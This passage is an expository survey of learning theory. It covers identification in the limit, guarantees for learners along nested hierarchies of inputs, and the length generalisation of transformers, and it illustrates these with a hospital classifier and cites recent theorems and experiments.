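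Some rule f in the class H, the *target*, is right about every input. At level k the learner receives the correct labels for all of X_k and outputs a predictor for all inputs. It knows the class, but it doesn't know in what order the inputs in X_k appeared. The *identification level* of a learner A on the target f is

N_A(f) = the smallest k such that A outputs f at level k and at every later level,

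or infinity if there is no such k. A predictor that is wrong about a single code doesn't count as a success.

Suppose the class has three rules: "flag nobody", "flag even codes" and "flag multiples of three". If the codes appear in their natural order, the first three labels are safe-safe-safe under the first rule, safe-dangerous-safe under the second and safe-safe-dangerous under the third. A learner can therefore tell which rule is the target by level 3.

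When each level adds a single input, this is a much older model called *identification in the limit*. E. Mark Gold introduced it in the 1960s, partly to study how children learn language. *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021) describes it as a popular formal model of learning until PAC learning arrived, and uses its limitations to explain some of the choices in the PAC definition.

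### Four promises

A guarantee that the learner will be right from some level onwards varies in strength with what that level may depend on. In every version, the learner is fixed before anyone knows the target or the hierarchy. The table gives Yang and colleagues' exact conditions for an infinite set of inputs.

| The level may depend on | The promise is possible exactly when |
|---|---|
| The target and the hierarchy | The class is countable |
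| The hierarchy only | The class is finite |
| The target only | The class has one rule, or two that agree on only finitely many inputs |
| Neither | The same condition as in the row above |

The last row corresponds to a PAC sample size.

### When the level may depend on everything

A class is countable if its rules can be listed as h₁, h₂, h₃, …. The rules that computer programs can compute form a countable class, because every program is a finite text. The class of all ways to label the endless codes is not countable.

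Given a list of the rules in a countable class, the learner outputs the first one that fits all the labels so far. If the target is h₇, each of the six earlier rules is wrong about some input. The regions eventually cover every input, so by some level the learner has seen a mistake by each of the six. From then on it outputs h₇.

Countability is also necessary. If a learner can identify a target, it outputs that target at some level, after seeing a finite labelled region. Two targets can't come from the same labelled region, because the learner gives only one output for each region. There are only countably many finite labelled regions, so the learner can identify only countably many targets. This holds even if the hierarchy is chosen separately for each target.

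Even with this guarantee, the learner may never know that it has succeeded. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) cites an example by the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which an operation called "quus" agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Suppose each input is a sum with a proposed answer, such as "68 + 57 = 125", and the label records whether the answer is right. The class contains ordinary addition and a version of quus for every possible limit in place of 57. If addition comes first on the list, the learner is right from level 1. But no finite region rules out the versions of quus with higher limits, so the learner's choice depends on the order of the list, which is a preference fixed in advance, like the weights in structural risk minimisation.

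Yang and colleagues show that the choice of hierarchy doesn't affect whether the labels eventually rule out every alternative to a target. The labels do this exactly when there is a finite set of inputs such that every other rule in the class differs from the target on at least one of them. Every hierarchy eventually includes all the inputs in such a set. In this class, every version of quus has such a set, but addition doesn't.

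The proofs concern what the labels determine, not what a computer can work out. For example, if the class contains all computable rules, checking whether a program fits the labels could never finish, because some programs never stop.

### When one level must serve every target

Suppose the hierarchy is known, and the hospital wants one level that is enough for all targets. If the class is finite, the hospital can take the largest of the levels needed for the separate targets, but no common level exists for an infinite class. A region of r inputs has at most 2^r labellings, so two rules in an infinite class must label it identically, and the learner can't be right about both. By the same count, a finite class of 59,050 rules needs a region of at least 16 inputs.

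The same reasoning shows that the best possible common level is the first at which every two rules in the class differ somewhere in the region. Before that level no learner can tell all the targets apart, and from that level on only one rule fits. For the three rules about codes, it is level 3 in the natural order.

### Three rules are too many

If there are infinitely many inputs and the class contains three or more rules, the hospital cannot fix the level before it knows the order in which the codes will appear.

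Let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be any three rules in the class. There are only two labels, so at each input at least two of the rules agree. Every input therefore belongs to the set where h₁ and h₂ agree, the set where h₁ and h₃ agree, or the set where h₂ and h₃ agree. There are infinitely many inputs, so at least one of these sets is infinite. Suppose the first set is infinite.

No learner can guarantee that it will identify h₁ by level N₁ and h₂ by level N₂ in every hierarchy, even though the level may depend on the target. A hierarchy that adds one input at a time can include only inputs on which the two rules agree until it has passed both levels. The learner then has the same labels under both targets and gives the same output, which can't equal both rules.

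In the example, "flag nobody" and "flag even codes" agree on the odd codes. If the first million codes to appear are odd, no learner can know which of the two rules is true before level 1,000,001, whereas level 3 was enough when the codes appeared in their natural order.

A class of two rules can be an exception. "Flag nobody" and "flag everybody" never agree, so one label identifies the target. Yang and colleagues remark that their results extend to any finite set of labels, but the threshold of three rules then has to change. With ten labels, a class can contain ten rules that each give everyone the same label, with a different label for each rule. These rules never agree, so a single labelled input identifies the target. But among eleven rules, some two must agree on infinitely many inputs.

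The argument also applies when there are finitely many inputs, although every hierarchy then eventually reveals all of them. With ten yes-or-no findings, there are 1,024 possible inputs. Among any three rules, some pair agrees on at least 342 of these inputs, so some ordering shows a learner 342 inputs before any on which those two rules differ.

By contrast, PAC learning for a class of three rules is easy. In the realizable case with ε = δ = 0.05, the counting formula shows that 82 examples are enough for any domain. An adversary who chooses the domain can make inputs on which two rules differ rare, but the test cases come from the same domain, so confusing the two rules then rarely causes an error. If the adversary instead chooses the hierarchy, it can hide the difference from the learner and still test the learner on it, because the test covers every input.

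### One mistake, but no common level

A learner can sometimes predict well long before it knows the target. Suppose that exactly one code is dangerous, so the class has one rule for each code. This class of *singletons* is infinite, so it has no common level. If the first million codes are all safe, the learner still can't tell which later code is dangerous.

Now suppose the learner only has to predict each label just before seeing it. If it answers "safe" until the dangerous code appears, it makes exactly one mistake, whatever the order of the codes.

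The *Littlestone dimension* measures how many mistakes a learner can be forced to make on a class in this kind of prediction. It is the largest d for which someone can plan d questions about inputs, each depending on the earlier answers, so that each of the 2^d sequences of answers fits some rule in the class. For singletons it is 1, because if the answer to the first question is "dangerous", only one rule is left, and that rule fixes the answer to any second question.

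*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) introduced mistake bounds of this kind. The best bound that holds for all targets and all orders is d.

- The learner keeps all the rules that fit the labels so far. For each new input, it divides them into those that flag it and those that don't, and predicts the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. If the prediction is wrong, the other group remains, and its dimension is lower than that of the two groups together. Otherwise both groups would have the full dimension d, and a question about this input followed by the plan for either group would give d + 1 questions. The dimension can fall at most d times, so the learner makes at most d mistakes.
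- An adversary can follow the plan of d questions and always give the answer that the learner didn't predict. Some rule in the class fits all these answers, so every learner can be forced into d mistakes.

Yang and colleagues extend the bound to nested hierarchies, where a level counts as one mistake if any prediction about its new inputs is wrong. A class of 59,050 rules has a Littlestone dimension of at most 15, since 2¹⁶ is more than 59,050. The learner therefore makes at most 15 mistakes along any hierarchy, but some hierarchies can delay identification of the correct rule for as long as there are inputs on which two of the rules agree.

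Every finite class has finite Littlestone dimension, and every class with finite Littlestone dimension is countable. The class of singletons is an infinite class with finite Littlestone dimension. If the learner runs over the codes in their natural order, it makes at most d mistakes. The positions of these mistakes determine the target, because the target differs from the learner's predictions at exactly those positions. There are only countably many lists of at most d positions, so the class is countable. Some countable classes have infinite Littlestone dimension, such as the class of rules that flag finitely many codes, in which every finite sequence of answers is possible.

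The bound on mistakes can also depend on the target. Lu (2023) proved in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* that a bound which depends on the target but not on the order of the inputs exists exactly when the class is a countable union of classes with finite Littlestone dimension. If the inputs are countable, as they are here, this means that the class is countable. Countability is enough because the list method gives such a bound. If the target is h₇, each mistake eliminates at least one of the six rules ahead of it, so there are at most six mistakes in any order. For every countable class, the hospital can therefore limit the mistakes on a given target without knowing the hierarchy, but it can't limit the identification level in this way once the class has three rules.

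### No free lunch for hierarchies

Yang and colleagues turn the three-rule argument into a no-free-lunch theorem. For any class of more than two rules on infinitely many inputs, and any number M, there is a single hierarchy along which every learner has an identification level above M for some target. This hierarchy can be chosen to add only one input per level.

The classical no-free-lunch theorem concerns a learner that knows nothing about the true rule, and the remedy is to restrict the class of rules. Here the class may contain only three rules, so restricting it further would hardly help. The learner needs to know something about the order in which the inputs will appear. If the class is finite and the hierarchy is fixed, some level is high enough for every rule in the class, but nobody can say how high it is without knowing the hierarchy.

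Most classes of practical interest, such as all computer programs or all neural networks of a given design, are infinite and have no common level even for a known hierarchy. Their rules can still be sorted by complexity, for example by program length or by the number of parameters and bits. If only finitely many rules have complexity s or less, these rules have a common level N(s) along any fixed hierarchy. N(s) is the level to train up to if the target has complexity at most s. It grows without limit as s grows, because a fixed region can separate only a limited number of rules.

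The class and the complexity measure do not determine, even roughly, how fast N(s) grows. For an infinite class sorted in this way and any growth rate B(s), Yang and colleagues construct a hierarchy, one input at a time, with N(s) > B(s) for all sufficiently large s.

1. Start with two rules that agree on infinitely many inputs.
2. Look only at rules more complex than this pair. There are infinitely many, but they can label the inputs revealed so far, together with the next input on a fixed list of all inputs, in only finitely many ways. So some three of them label all these inputs identically. By the three-rule argument, two of the three also agree on infinitely many of the inputs where the first pair agrees. These two form the new pair.
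3. Reveal inputs on which both pairs agree, until the number of revealed inputs is at least B(s) for the complexity s of the new pair.
4. Reveal the next input on the fixed list, so that no input is left out for ever, and go back to step 2 with the new pair.

For any complexity s between that of the old pair and that of the new pair, the rules considered include the old pair, whose two members still agree on the first B(s) inputs. So B(s) levels are not enough to tell them apart.

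A bound for inputs ordered by length therefore does not by itself give a guarantee for the same models under another ordering. Yang and colleagues mention ordering by theorem difficulty or by planning horizon.

Any countable list of rules also has an unusually helpful hierarchy, one that separates the first m rules by level m. Level m adds, for each earlier rule, an input on which h_m differs from it, along with the next input on a fixed list. This hierarchy may not be computable. For some ways of describing rules, no program can decide whether two descriptions give the same rule. If such a class had a computable hierarchy and a computable upper bound on N(s), a program could compare any two descriptions on all inputs up to the level that the bound gives for the more complex one. Finding no difference would mean that the rules were the same, so the program could decide whether any two descriptions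 give the same rule, which is impossible.

### Allowing some error

Some codes are more common than others, and a hospital might accept a classifier that is wrong about a few rare ones. Suppose that half of all patients have code 1, a quarter have code 2, an eighth have code 3, and so on.

Along a known hierarchy the error always tends to zero. A predictor that fits the labels so far can be wrong only about codes it hasn't seen, and after ten codes in the natural order these account for only 0.1% of patients. This bound holds for every hypothesis class, even an uncountable one, because it counts every unseen code as a possible mistake. A predictor that memorises the labels and answers "safe" for everything else has the same guarantee, so the guarantee comes from having seen the codes of most patients and doesn't show that a predictor can extrapolate to the rest.

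If the hierarchy is unknown, allowing some error doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose only odd codes have appeared, and the target is either "flag nobody" or "flag even codes". The observed labels are the same under both targets, so the learner outputs the same predictor, which at each even code is wrong under one of the two. Even codes account for a third of patients, so the two error rates add up to at least one third, and one of them is at least one sixth, however many odd codes the learner sees.

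Yang and colleagues prove that, if every input has a positive probability, every class of more than two rules has some positive error ε for which no level works along all hierarchies. But this error may be very small. If even codes accounted for only 1% of patients, a hospital that tolerated an error of 1% wouldn't need to tell these two rules apart. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for every ε, but a particular hospital with a particular ε might still be safe.

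### Sampling at random

Random sampling can also replace the hierarchy. Suppose the training codes are drawn independently from a distribution Q, while the test cases come from another distribution P.

If Q gives every code a positive probability, a finite class can be learned exactly. A large enough sample probably contains, for every two rules, an input on which they differ, so only the target fits. The number of examples needed depends on α, the smallest probability, over all pairs of rules, that the two differ on an input drawn from Q. With three rules and α equal to one in a million, about 4.1 million examples are enough to identify the target with 95% probability. The learner is then right on every input, whatever P is. The 82 examples of the PAC guarantee would not be enough, because P might consist mostly of patients that Q produces once in a million draws.

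If Q leaves some inputs out, the guarantee can fail completely. A hospital that draws only odd codes will never learn whether even codes are dangerous, however many examples it collects. For every class of three or more rules, Yang and colleagues construct a Q that can produce infinitely many different inputs but leaves two of the rules indistinguishable. If P gives every input a positive probability, every learner has an error above some fixed ε, with probability at least one half, for at least one of these two rules as the target. The number of different inputs in the training data matters less than whether they include inputs that separate the rules still consistent with the data.

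### Positive examples only

Even the strongest guarantee can become possible with a different kind of data. Suppose the inputs are points with whole-number coordinates, and each rule flags the points on one line y = at + b, where a and b are whole numbers. The learner sees only points on the true line. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so any two distinct examples identify the line, even though the class is infinite.

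This doesn't contradict the three-rule argument. With both kinds of label, a hierarchy can begin with a million points that lie on neither of two lines, and these don't help determine which line is the true one. With only positive examples, this can't happen, because every point lies on the true line. Yang and colleagues prove that if every rule flags infinitely many inputs, a uniform level exists if and only if, for some fixed s, any two rules share at most s flagged inputs. Level s + 1 is then enough.

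Few classes have this property, and for most classes positive examples are much less informative than complete labels. Gold's results on languages illustrate this. A language here is a set of strings, and the learner sees its strings one by one, possibly with repetitions. According to *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Gold showed that a collection containing every finite set of strings and one infinite language L can't be identified in the limit from positive examples.

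In the proof, an adversary chooses examples that make the learner keep changing its guess forever. The adversary repeats one string of L until the learner guesses the language containing only that string. The learner must eventually do so, because that language might be the true one. The adversary then adds a second string of L and repeats both until the learner guesses the language containing just those two, and continues adding strings in this way. Over the infinite sequence, the adversary shows every string of L, but the learner never settles on L.

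In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which a countable collection of languages can be identified from positive examples alone. Each language must contain a finite *tell-tale set* of strings, chosen so that no proper subset of that language in the collection contains them all. In Gold's example, L has no tell-tale set, because every finite set of its strings is itself a language in the collection. With complete labels, any countable collection can be identified.

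### Is exact identification too much to ask?

No direct reply to Yang and colleagues seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but work on related problems is relevant to the main objections to their framework.

One objection is that nobody needs a rule that is right about every input. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, call exact identification "generally too stringent", and *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) describes identification in the limit as already very restrictive. Both judgements are about learning from positive examples, where Angluin's condition excludes many natural collections. With complete labels, requiring exactness alone restricts little, since any countable class can be learned exactly. The requirement becomes restrictive when the level has to be known in advance, and the result on small errors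 shows that allowing them helps only up to a point.

Researchers have found easier goals. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan ask the learner only to produce new strings of the true language, and prove that this is possible in the limit for every countable collection of languages. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) lets the learner keep a short list of guesses. Neither helps the hospital much. A generator can avoid doubtful strings, but a classifier must classify every patient who arrives, and a list of rules that disagree about a patient doesn't settle the decision.

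For hospitals chosen by an adversary, Dwork and colleagues set the relative goal of doing about as well as the worst surviving rule. This goal would be easy to reach in a nested hierarchy, since any rule that fits the labels so far is a survivor. But the guarantee would be empty as long as a bad rule survives, which can happen in a hierarchy of odd codes.

### Wrong labels

Yang and colleagues assume that every label is correct and leave noisy labels to future work. This gap matters because a single wrong label can permanently eliminate a rule. For example, if someone records code 4 as safe by mistake, the list method discards "flag even codes".

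For a finite class, the hospital can correct for wrong labels if it knows that there are at most b of them. It waits until every two rules differ on at least 2b + 1 of the revealed inputs, then picks the rule with the fewest mismatches. The true rule has at most b mismatches and every other rule has at least b + 1. For the three rules about codes in their natural order, allowing for one wrong label raises the level from 3 to 9. This method works only if the rules differ on enough inputs. Two singletons differ on only two codes, and if the label of the one dangerous code is wrong, the data cannot reveal the error.

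Learners can tolerate more noise when the goal is weaker. For the same classes as in the noise-free case, Lu gives a learner that makes on the order of √T more mistakes over T predictions than any fixed rule in the class, ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the rule. The survey in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) traces noisy versions of Gold's model back to the 1980s. It includes a 1994 version by Jain that allows infinitely many errors if they are sparse enough.

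Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju do not assume that the collection contains the true language. Their learner receives random positive examples and looks for the language most likely to contain the next one. For any countable collection, its excess error falls almost exponentially with the number of examples, provided that some language in the collection achieves the lowest possible error. If none does, the excess error can fall arbitrarily slowly. The goal is weaker, however, because a language that contains every possible string achieves it trivially. The guarantee also covers only new strings from the same distribution, so it is robust to noise because it no longer requires extrapolation.

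### Real hierarchies are not out to deceive

Another objection is that nobody arranges data to hide the difference between two rules. Linguists have long made this complaint about Gold's model. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* points out that the model requires success on every presentation of a language, "no matter how bizarre or misleading".

The objection applies to guarantees that must hold for all hierarchies, but not to those for a known hierarchy. Yang and colleagues in effect accept this, since they conclude that a guarantee has to be about a class and a hierarchy together. Their no-free-lunch theorem is then a reason not to carry a guarantee from one ordering to another.

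Even without an adversary, data can fail to distinguish between two rules. If a hospital's records cover only stays of up to five days, and a complication starts on the sixth, then "flag nobody" and "flag everyone with the complication" fit the records equally well.

Structure in the hypothesis class can make extrapolation possible even when the hierarchy provides little information. He and Wu study learners that process an input step by step. If a learner's action depends on a quantity that keeps growing with the input, such as a position or a count, then for every training size another learner behaves identically on all the training inputs but differently on some longer one. If its action depends only on a finite internal state, the current symbol, and whether things match, it can encounter only finitely many situations and follow only finitely many rules, so some training size is enough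 to identify the right one.

This fits the theorem for finite classes along a known hierarchy. He and Wu trained a machine of this kind on strings of at most five symbols. After they enlarged its memory, it reversed a string of a million symbols without error. They had built the memory from the theory, and the machine learned only how to control it, so much of the knowledge needed for extrapolation was in the design before training started.

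For functions with numerical inputs, *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that some learners stay accurate slightly outside the training region, whatever the test distribution there. Their error tends to zero as the sample grows, on cubes whose sides are longer than the training cube's by a constant amount. The results assume structure in the target function and a fixed test region close to the training data, whereas an adversary in the setting of Yang and colleagues has far more freedom.

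The assumption that the learner sees every label in a region may be harder to defend than the assumption of an adversary. There are about 2.2 trillion binary strings with at most 40 symbols, and no training set contains them all with their labels. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) avoids this assumption for strings ordered by length. It combines a PAC-style guarantee for random strings up to a given length with a separate argument that extends the guarantee to longer strings.

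## Training on short inputs and testing on long ones

Most research on extrapolation orders the inputs by length. Level N of this nested hierarchy contains every string of at most N symbols. Research on *length generalisation* asks whether a learner that has seen short strings will be right about longer ones. In the hospital, a string could be a patient's fever chart, with a 1 for each day of fever and a 0 for each day without, and the records might cover only short stays.

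Transformers that learn a task on short inputs often fail on longer ones, and making the model larger doesn't necessarily help. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) further trained four versions of Google's language model LaMDA, with between 244 million and 64 billion weights, on two tasks. The first was parity, or deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, with 10 to 21 bits in training and 3 to 40 in the test. The second was working out the final value of a true-or-false variable in a short program, with three to eight steps in training and up to 19 in the test. At every model size, accuracy was almost perfect at the training lengths but fell quickly at longer ones.

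A follow-up experiment suggests why. Every string had 30 bits, and only the number of 1s varied, from 10 to 20 in training and from 1 to 30 in the test. The models were right every time within the training range and no better than chance outside it. Anil and colleagues infer that the models count all the 1s at once and learn a separate answer for each count, instead of going through the string and updating a running parity. Those answers don't help with counts outside the training range.

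Training on the intermediate steps as well didn't solve the problem. On strings longer than those in training, the models made mistakes even in the first few steps. A version with 128 billion weights did much better when it was given a few short worked examples in its prompt and no further training. It solved parity problems with up to 20 steps far more often than chance.

### Which tasks extend

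In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on short inputs and found that their performance on longer ones depends on the task.

| Task | Longest training input | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | 60 | nearly perfect up to 150 |
| Copying a string with no repeated symbols | 40 | perfect at 50 |
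| Finding the most frequent of 52 symbols | 10 | median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copying a string of only two symbols | up to about 50 | fails |
| Addition and parity | various | no better than chance at five or more symbols beyond training |

Their explanation uses RASP-L, a small programming language in which a single transformer layer can carry out each line, with no loops and almost no arithmetic on positions. They conjecture that a transformer trained on short inputs is likely to succeed on longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data rule out any shorter program that works only on short inputs.

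Ordinary addition is awkward for such a program because it must match digits by position, and the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the last. Zhou and colleagues therefore labelled each digit's position with a letter and wrote the answer from right to left. Most models trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when the carry ran through every digit. For those sums, the labels were enough only when the training data also included many long carries. These are improvements, but extending addition from 40 to 50 digits does not guarantee that it will work at all lengths.

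Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) formalised the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They used *C-RASP*, a related language whose programs count how many earlier positions meet a condition and compare the counts. For tasks that such a program can solve, they prove that an idealised learner is right at every length once its training strings are long enough, though the theorem doesn't give that length. They also prove that their idealised transformers can't copy strings with repeated symbols, which fits the failure in the table.

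### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

The problem remains for small transformers trained from scratch. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses binary addition as its main test because standard transformers struggle with it unless the digits have position labels. The training examples have fewer than 20 digits and the test examples have 20 to 60. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that extrapolating reliably to much longer inputs is still hard, even with careful tuning.

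One way around the difficulty is to extend the training data step by step. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a standard transformer answers problems slightly longer than those it has trained on, trains on its own answers, then repeats this with longer problems. Transformers trained this way solved arithmetic, maze and string problems far beyond the original training lengths. Wrong answers can become training labels and cause more errors in the next round. To limit this, the method discards answers that are suspiciously short or that lose a majority vote among several models.

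Another way is to keep each piece of reasoning short. The paper on low-precision transformers trained a model on Sudoku puzzles to reason in segments and summarise its progress between them. The total length of the reasoning grew by orders of magnitude between training and test, but each segment stayed about as long as in training. According to the paper, handling more segments is much easier than handling longer ones.

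Tests of large commercial models give a mixed picture:

- **Adding two numbers.** *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped well below 100% as the numbers got longer. Misaligned digits and wrong carries explained 62.9% of GPT-5's mistakes and about 90% of those of the other two. The only tested model that avoided the drop was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.
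- **Following chains of simple links.** In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026), GPT-5-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2, which write out long chains of thought, had error rates of about 1% even at a problem size of 144. Gemini-3-Flash, which the paper counts among the non-reasoning models, reached about 22%, and non-reasoning DeepSeek models did much worse.
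- **Deep step-by-step problems.** *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested a Sol model from OpenAI and an Opus model from Anthropic. Without tools, each solved 3 of 100 problems at a depth of 127, and at 255 they solved one and none. When they could write and run code, the score was 44 out of 50.

These tests can't separate extrapolation from ordinary difficulty, because outsiders don't know which lengths the training data contained. They suggest that writing out steps, and especially running code, helps more with long inputs than improving the model's direct answers would. A program for addition works for inputs of any length, so the model only has to write it correctly once.

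### How long is long enough?

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, ask how long the training strings must be for a learner to generalise to longer ones, if it sees the correct label of every string up to that length. They call this length the *length complexity*, and it depends on the complexity c of the true rule. It is the common identification level of all rules of complexity at most c, with the inputs in order of length. This is the shortest length for which every two of these rules differ on some string up to that length.

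A learner that outputs the simplest rule that fits the data always succeeds at this length, and it doesn't need to know c. A wrong output would be a rule that is no more complex than the true rule and agrees with it on all the training strings, which the definition rules out.

A *finite automaton* reads a string one symbol at a time, and its only memory is which of its q states it is in. The state after the last symbol determines the label. If two automata with at most q states each agree on every string of up to 2q − 2 symbols, they also agree on all longer strings. For five states, that length is 8 symbols.

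The hospital could consider two rules with five states each. One flags patients with 4, 9, 14, … days of fever, and the other flags patients with 4, 8, 12, … days. For stays of up to seven days, both rules flag only patients with exactly four days of fever. They first disagree on a patient with eight days of fever, so inputs of eight symbols are sometimes necessary to tell two such rules apart.

The following argument shows that eight are always enough.

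1. Put the states of both automata in one list, ten in all, and sort them into two groups, those that give a flag and those that don't.
2. Split a group if its members move to different groups when they read the same symbol. After k rounds of splitting, two states are in the same group exactly when no string of up to k symbols leads them to different labels.
3. Each round creates at least one new group or changes nothing, and once a round changes nothing, no later round will.
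4. There are two groups at the start and can't be more than ten, so the splitting ends after at most eight rounds. If the starting states of the two automata are still together, the automata agree on every string.

(If all ten states give the same label at the start, the automata are trivially equal.)

The learner needs 511 labels in this case, one for each binary string of up to eight symbols, including the empty one. But the guarantee assumes that the true rule has at most five states. If the hospital's true rule flags only patients with exactly four days of fever, it takes six states. The data can't distinguish it from the simpler rule "4, 9, 14, …", because the two agree on all strings of up to eight symbols. The learner therefore outputs the simpler rule and is wrong about a patient with nine days of fever. Chen and colleagues show that a learner that must stay silent until it is certain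 fails even for the class of all rules that flag finitely many strings, unless it knows an upper limit on the complexity of the true rule.

### When no program can compute the length

The required length is finite for every c, but for some classes no program can compute even an upper bound on it. Chen and colleagues prove that a computable bound exists for a class exactly when a program can decide whether two given descriptions give the same rule.

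If a program can decide whether two descriptions give the same rule, it can list all pairs of descriptions of complexity at most c and discard those that give the same rule. For each remaining pair, it can search the strings in order of length until it finds one on which the two rules differ. The length of the longest string found gives the bound. The argument about computable hierarchies in the previous section proves the converse.

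*Linear context-free grammars* have no computable bound on the training length needed. A grammar generates strings by repeatedly replacing placeholder symbols, and in a linear grammar each replacement contains at most one new placeholder. For example, replacing S by 0S0, by 1S1 or by nothing generates the strings of even length that read the same in both directions. No program can decide, for every pair of linear grammars, whether the two generate the same strings. As a result, although the simplest-rule learner finds the right grammar at some training length, no program can calculate a sufficient length from the grammar's size.

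### Bounds for programs that resemble transformers

Chen and colleagues prove bounds for two restricted versions of C-RASP. The simplest programs have one layer and flag a string if

a × (number of 1s) − b × (length) − d > 0,

where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. With a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0, the program flags patients who had a fever on more than half of their days. Training strings need a length of at most order T². The reason is that two different fractions b/a with denominators up to T are at least 1/T² apart. A string of order T² symbols can have a share of 1s between the two fractions, and the resulting differences are large enough to outweigh the offsets d. For a restricted class of programs with two layers and K counting heads in the first, the bound is T^(O(K)), which is polynomial in T but exponential in K.

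Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that full C-RASP has no computable length generalization bound, even with two layers. Their proof turns equations into programs.

1. Take any polynomial equation whose unknowns are whole numbers, and break it into small equations of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x × y = z.
2. Represent the value of each unknown by the number of times its letter occurs in a string. For 2 × 3 = 6, the string has two x's, followed by three blocks that each contain two z's and one y. Each block also contains a marked copy of these letters, so that the program can check the size of the blocks by comparing running counts.
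3. Join the strings for the small equations with separators, and check that each unknown has the same count in every part.

The resulting program accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. If the length bound were computable, a computer could test every string up to the bound and so decide whether a given equation of this kind has a solution. This is Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm can solve.

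This result doesn't contradict the earlier bound for two layers, because the restricted programs can't compare a count with a constant. For example, they can't check that brackets are nested at most four deep, which a full two-layer program can do.

C-RASP programs recognise exactly the same sets of strings as transformers that use fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, where the precision grows slowly with the input length. No algorithm can therefore decide in general whether such a transformer has been trained on enough data. If the precision inside attention is also fixed, as on real hardware, the transformers are equivalent to a weaker language, positive C-RASP, which can count only up to a threshold. For this language, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues give a computable bound on the training length needed, exponential in the size of the program, and prove that exponential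 length is sometimes necessary. For example, the rule "flag anyone with at least 1,048,576 days of fever" takes only about 20 bits to write down, but it gives the same answers as "flag nobody" on every shorter string.

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) requires only that the learned transformer approximately agrees with the true one on all longer inputs. Its bounds depend on quantities such as the size of the weights and how far back the network looks, and they are exponential for two layers. The networks must be smooth, meaning that a small change in a layer's input causes a limited change in its output. Networks that imitate C-RASP programs don't seem to satisfy this condition, so the theorem of Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues doesn't rule out such bounds.

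### Fewer strings or longer ones

A real learner gets only a random sample of strings. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* shows how the number of strings, N, and their maximum length, K, can compensate for each other in fixed-precision transformers without position information.

The proof compares the learned transformer with the true one by building an automaton that records whether their outputs have ever differed. This automaton can stay in a state or move on, but it can never return to a state it has left, much as a symbol that has appeared in a string can't later become one that has never appeared. Let C be an upper bound on the longest chain of moves. If K is below C, some differences may never show up in training. If K is above C, the error on longer strings is at most of order

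1/(N × a), where a is the probability that a random string of K symbols is sure to have finished the chain.

For an alphabet of s symbols, the paper uses the probability of at least C successes in K trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. With two symbols and C = 10, this probability is 1 in 1,024 at K = 10 and about 59% at K = 20. By this bound, doubling the string length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600 and the total number of symbols by a factor of about 300. Increasing the length to 30 reduces the total number of symbols by only about another tenth.

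The paper's experiments with ordinary training showed the same pattern. In one task, the network had to recognise whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had occurred, and the test strings were five times as long as the training strings. For the same total number of training symbols, fewer, longer strings often worked better than more, shorter ones. More complex tasks needed longer strings and more of them, while the size of the trained network mattered much less.

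The theorem explains this trade-off but can't be used to choose a training length for a real model. For a model with 32 layers, 16-bit numbers, 64-dimensional attention heads and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, both of the paper's formulas for C give more than 10¹⁰⁰.

### Using a length bound

The exact bounds assume complete data. This is already infeasible for an automaton with 20 states, because the learner needs every string of up to 38 symbols. A random sample may miss the few strings that distinguish one rule from another. In the example with five states, only one of the 256 strings with eight symbols distinguishes the two rules.

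The bounds for complete data also assume a learner that finds the simplest fitting rule. Finding the smallest automaton that fits the data is NP-hard, and gradient training doesn't attempt it directly. Anil and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with different learning rates and batch sizes. The resulting models had similar error at the training lengths but very different accuracy on longer strings. Low error on short inputs is therefore weak evidence of low error on long ones, even if the network can represent the right rule.

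In practice, models usually extend only partly to longer inputs. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers extended from length 50 to 150, or from 40 to 500, before their accuracy fell. They also cite a 2021 study in which models with up to 3 billion weights couldn't add 20-digit numbers after training on 15 digits, although training on 30 digits was enough for 60. A hospital that trains a classifier on stays of up to 30 days should therefore test it on longer ones. With 738 labelled records of 60-day stays, it can estimate the error rate at that length to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, but this guarantees nothing about 90-day stays. If it has enough long records, it should probably use some of them for training.

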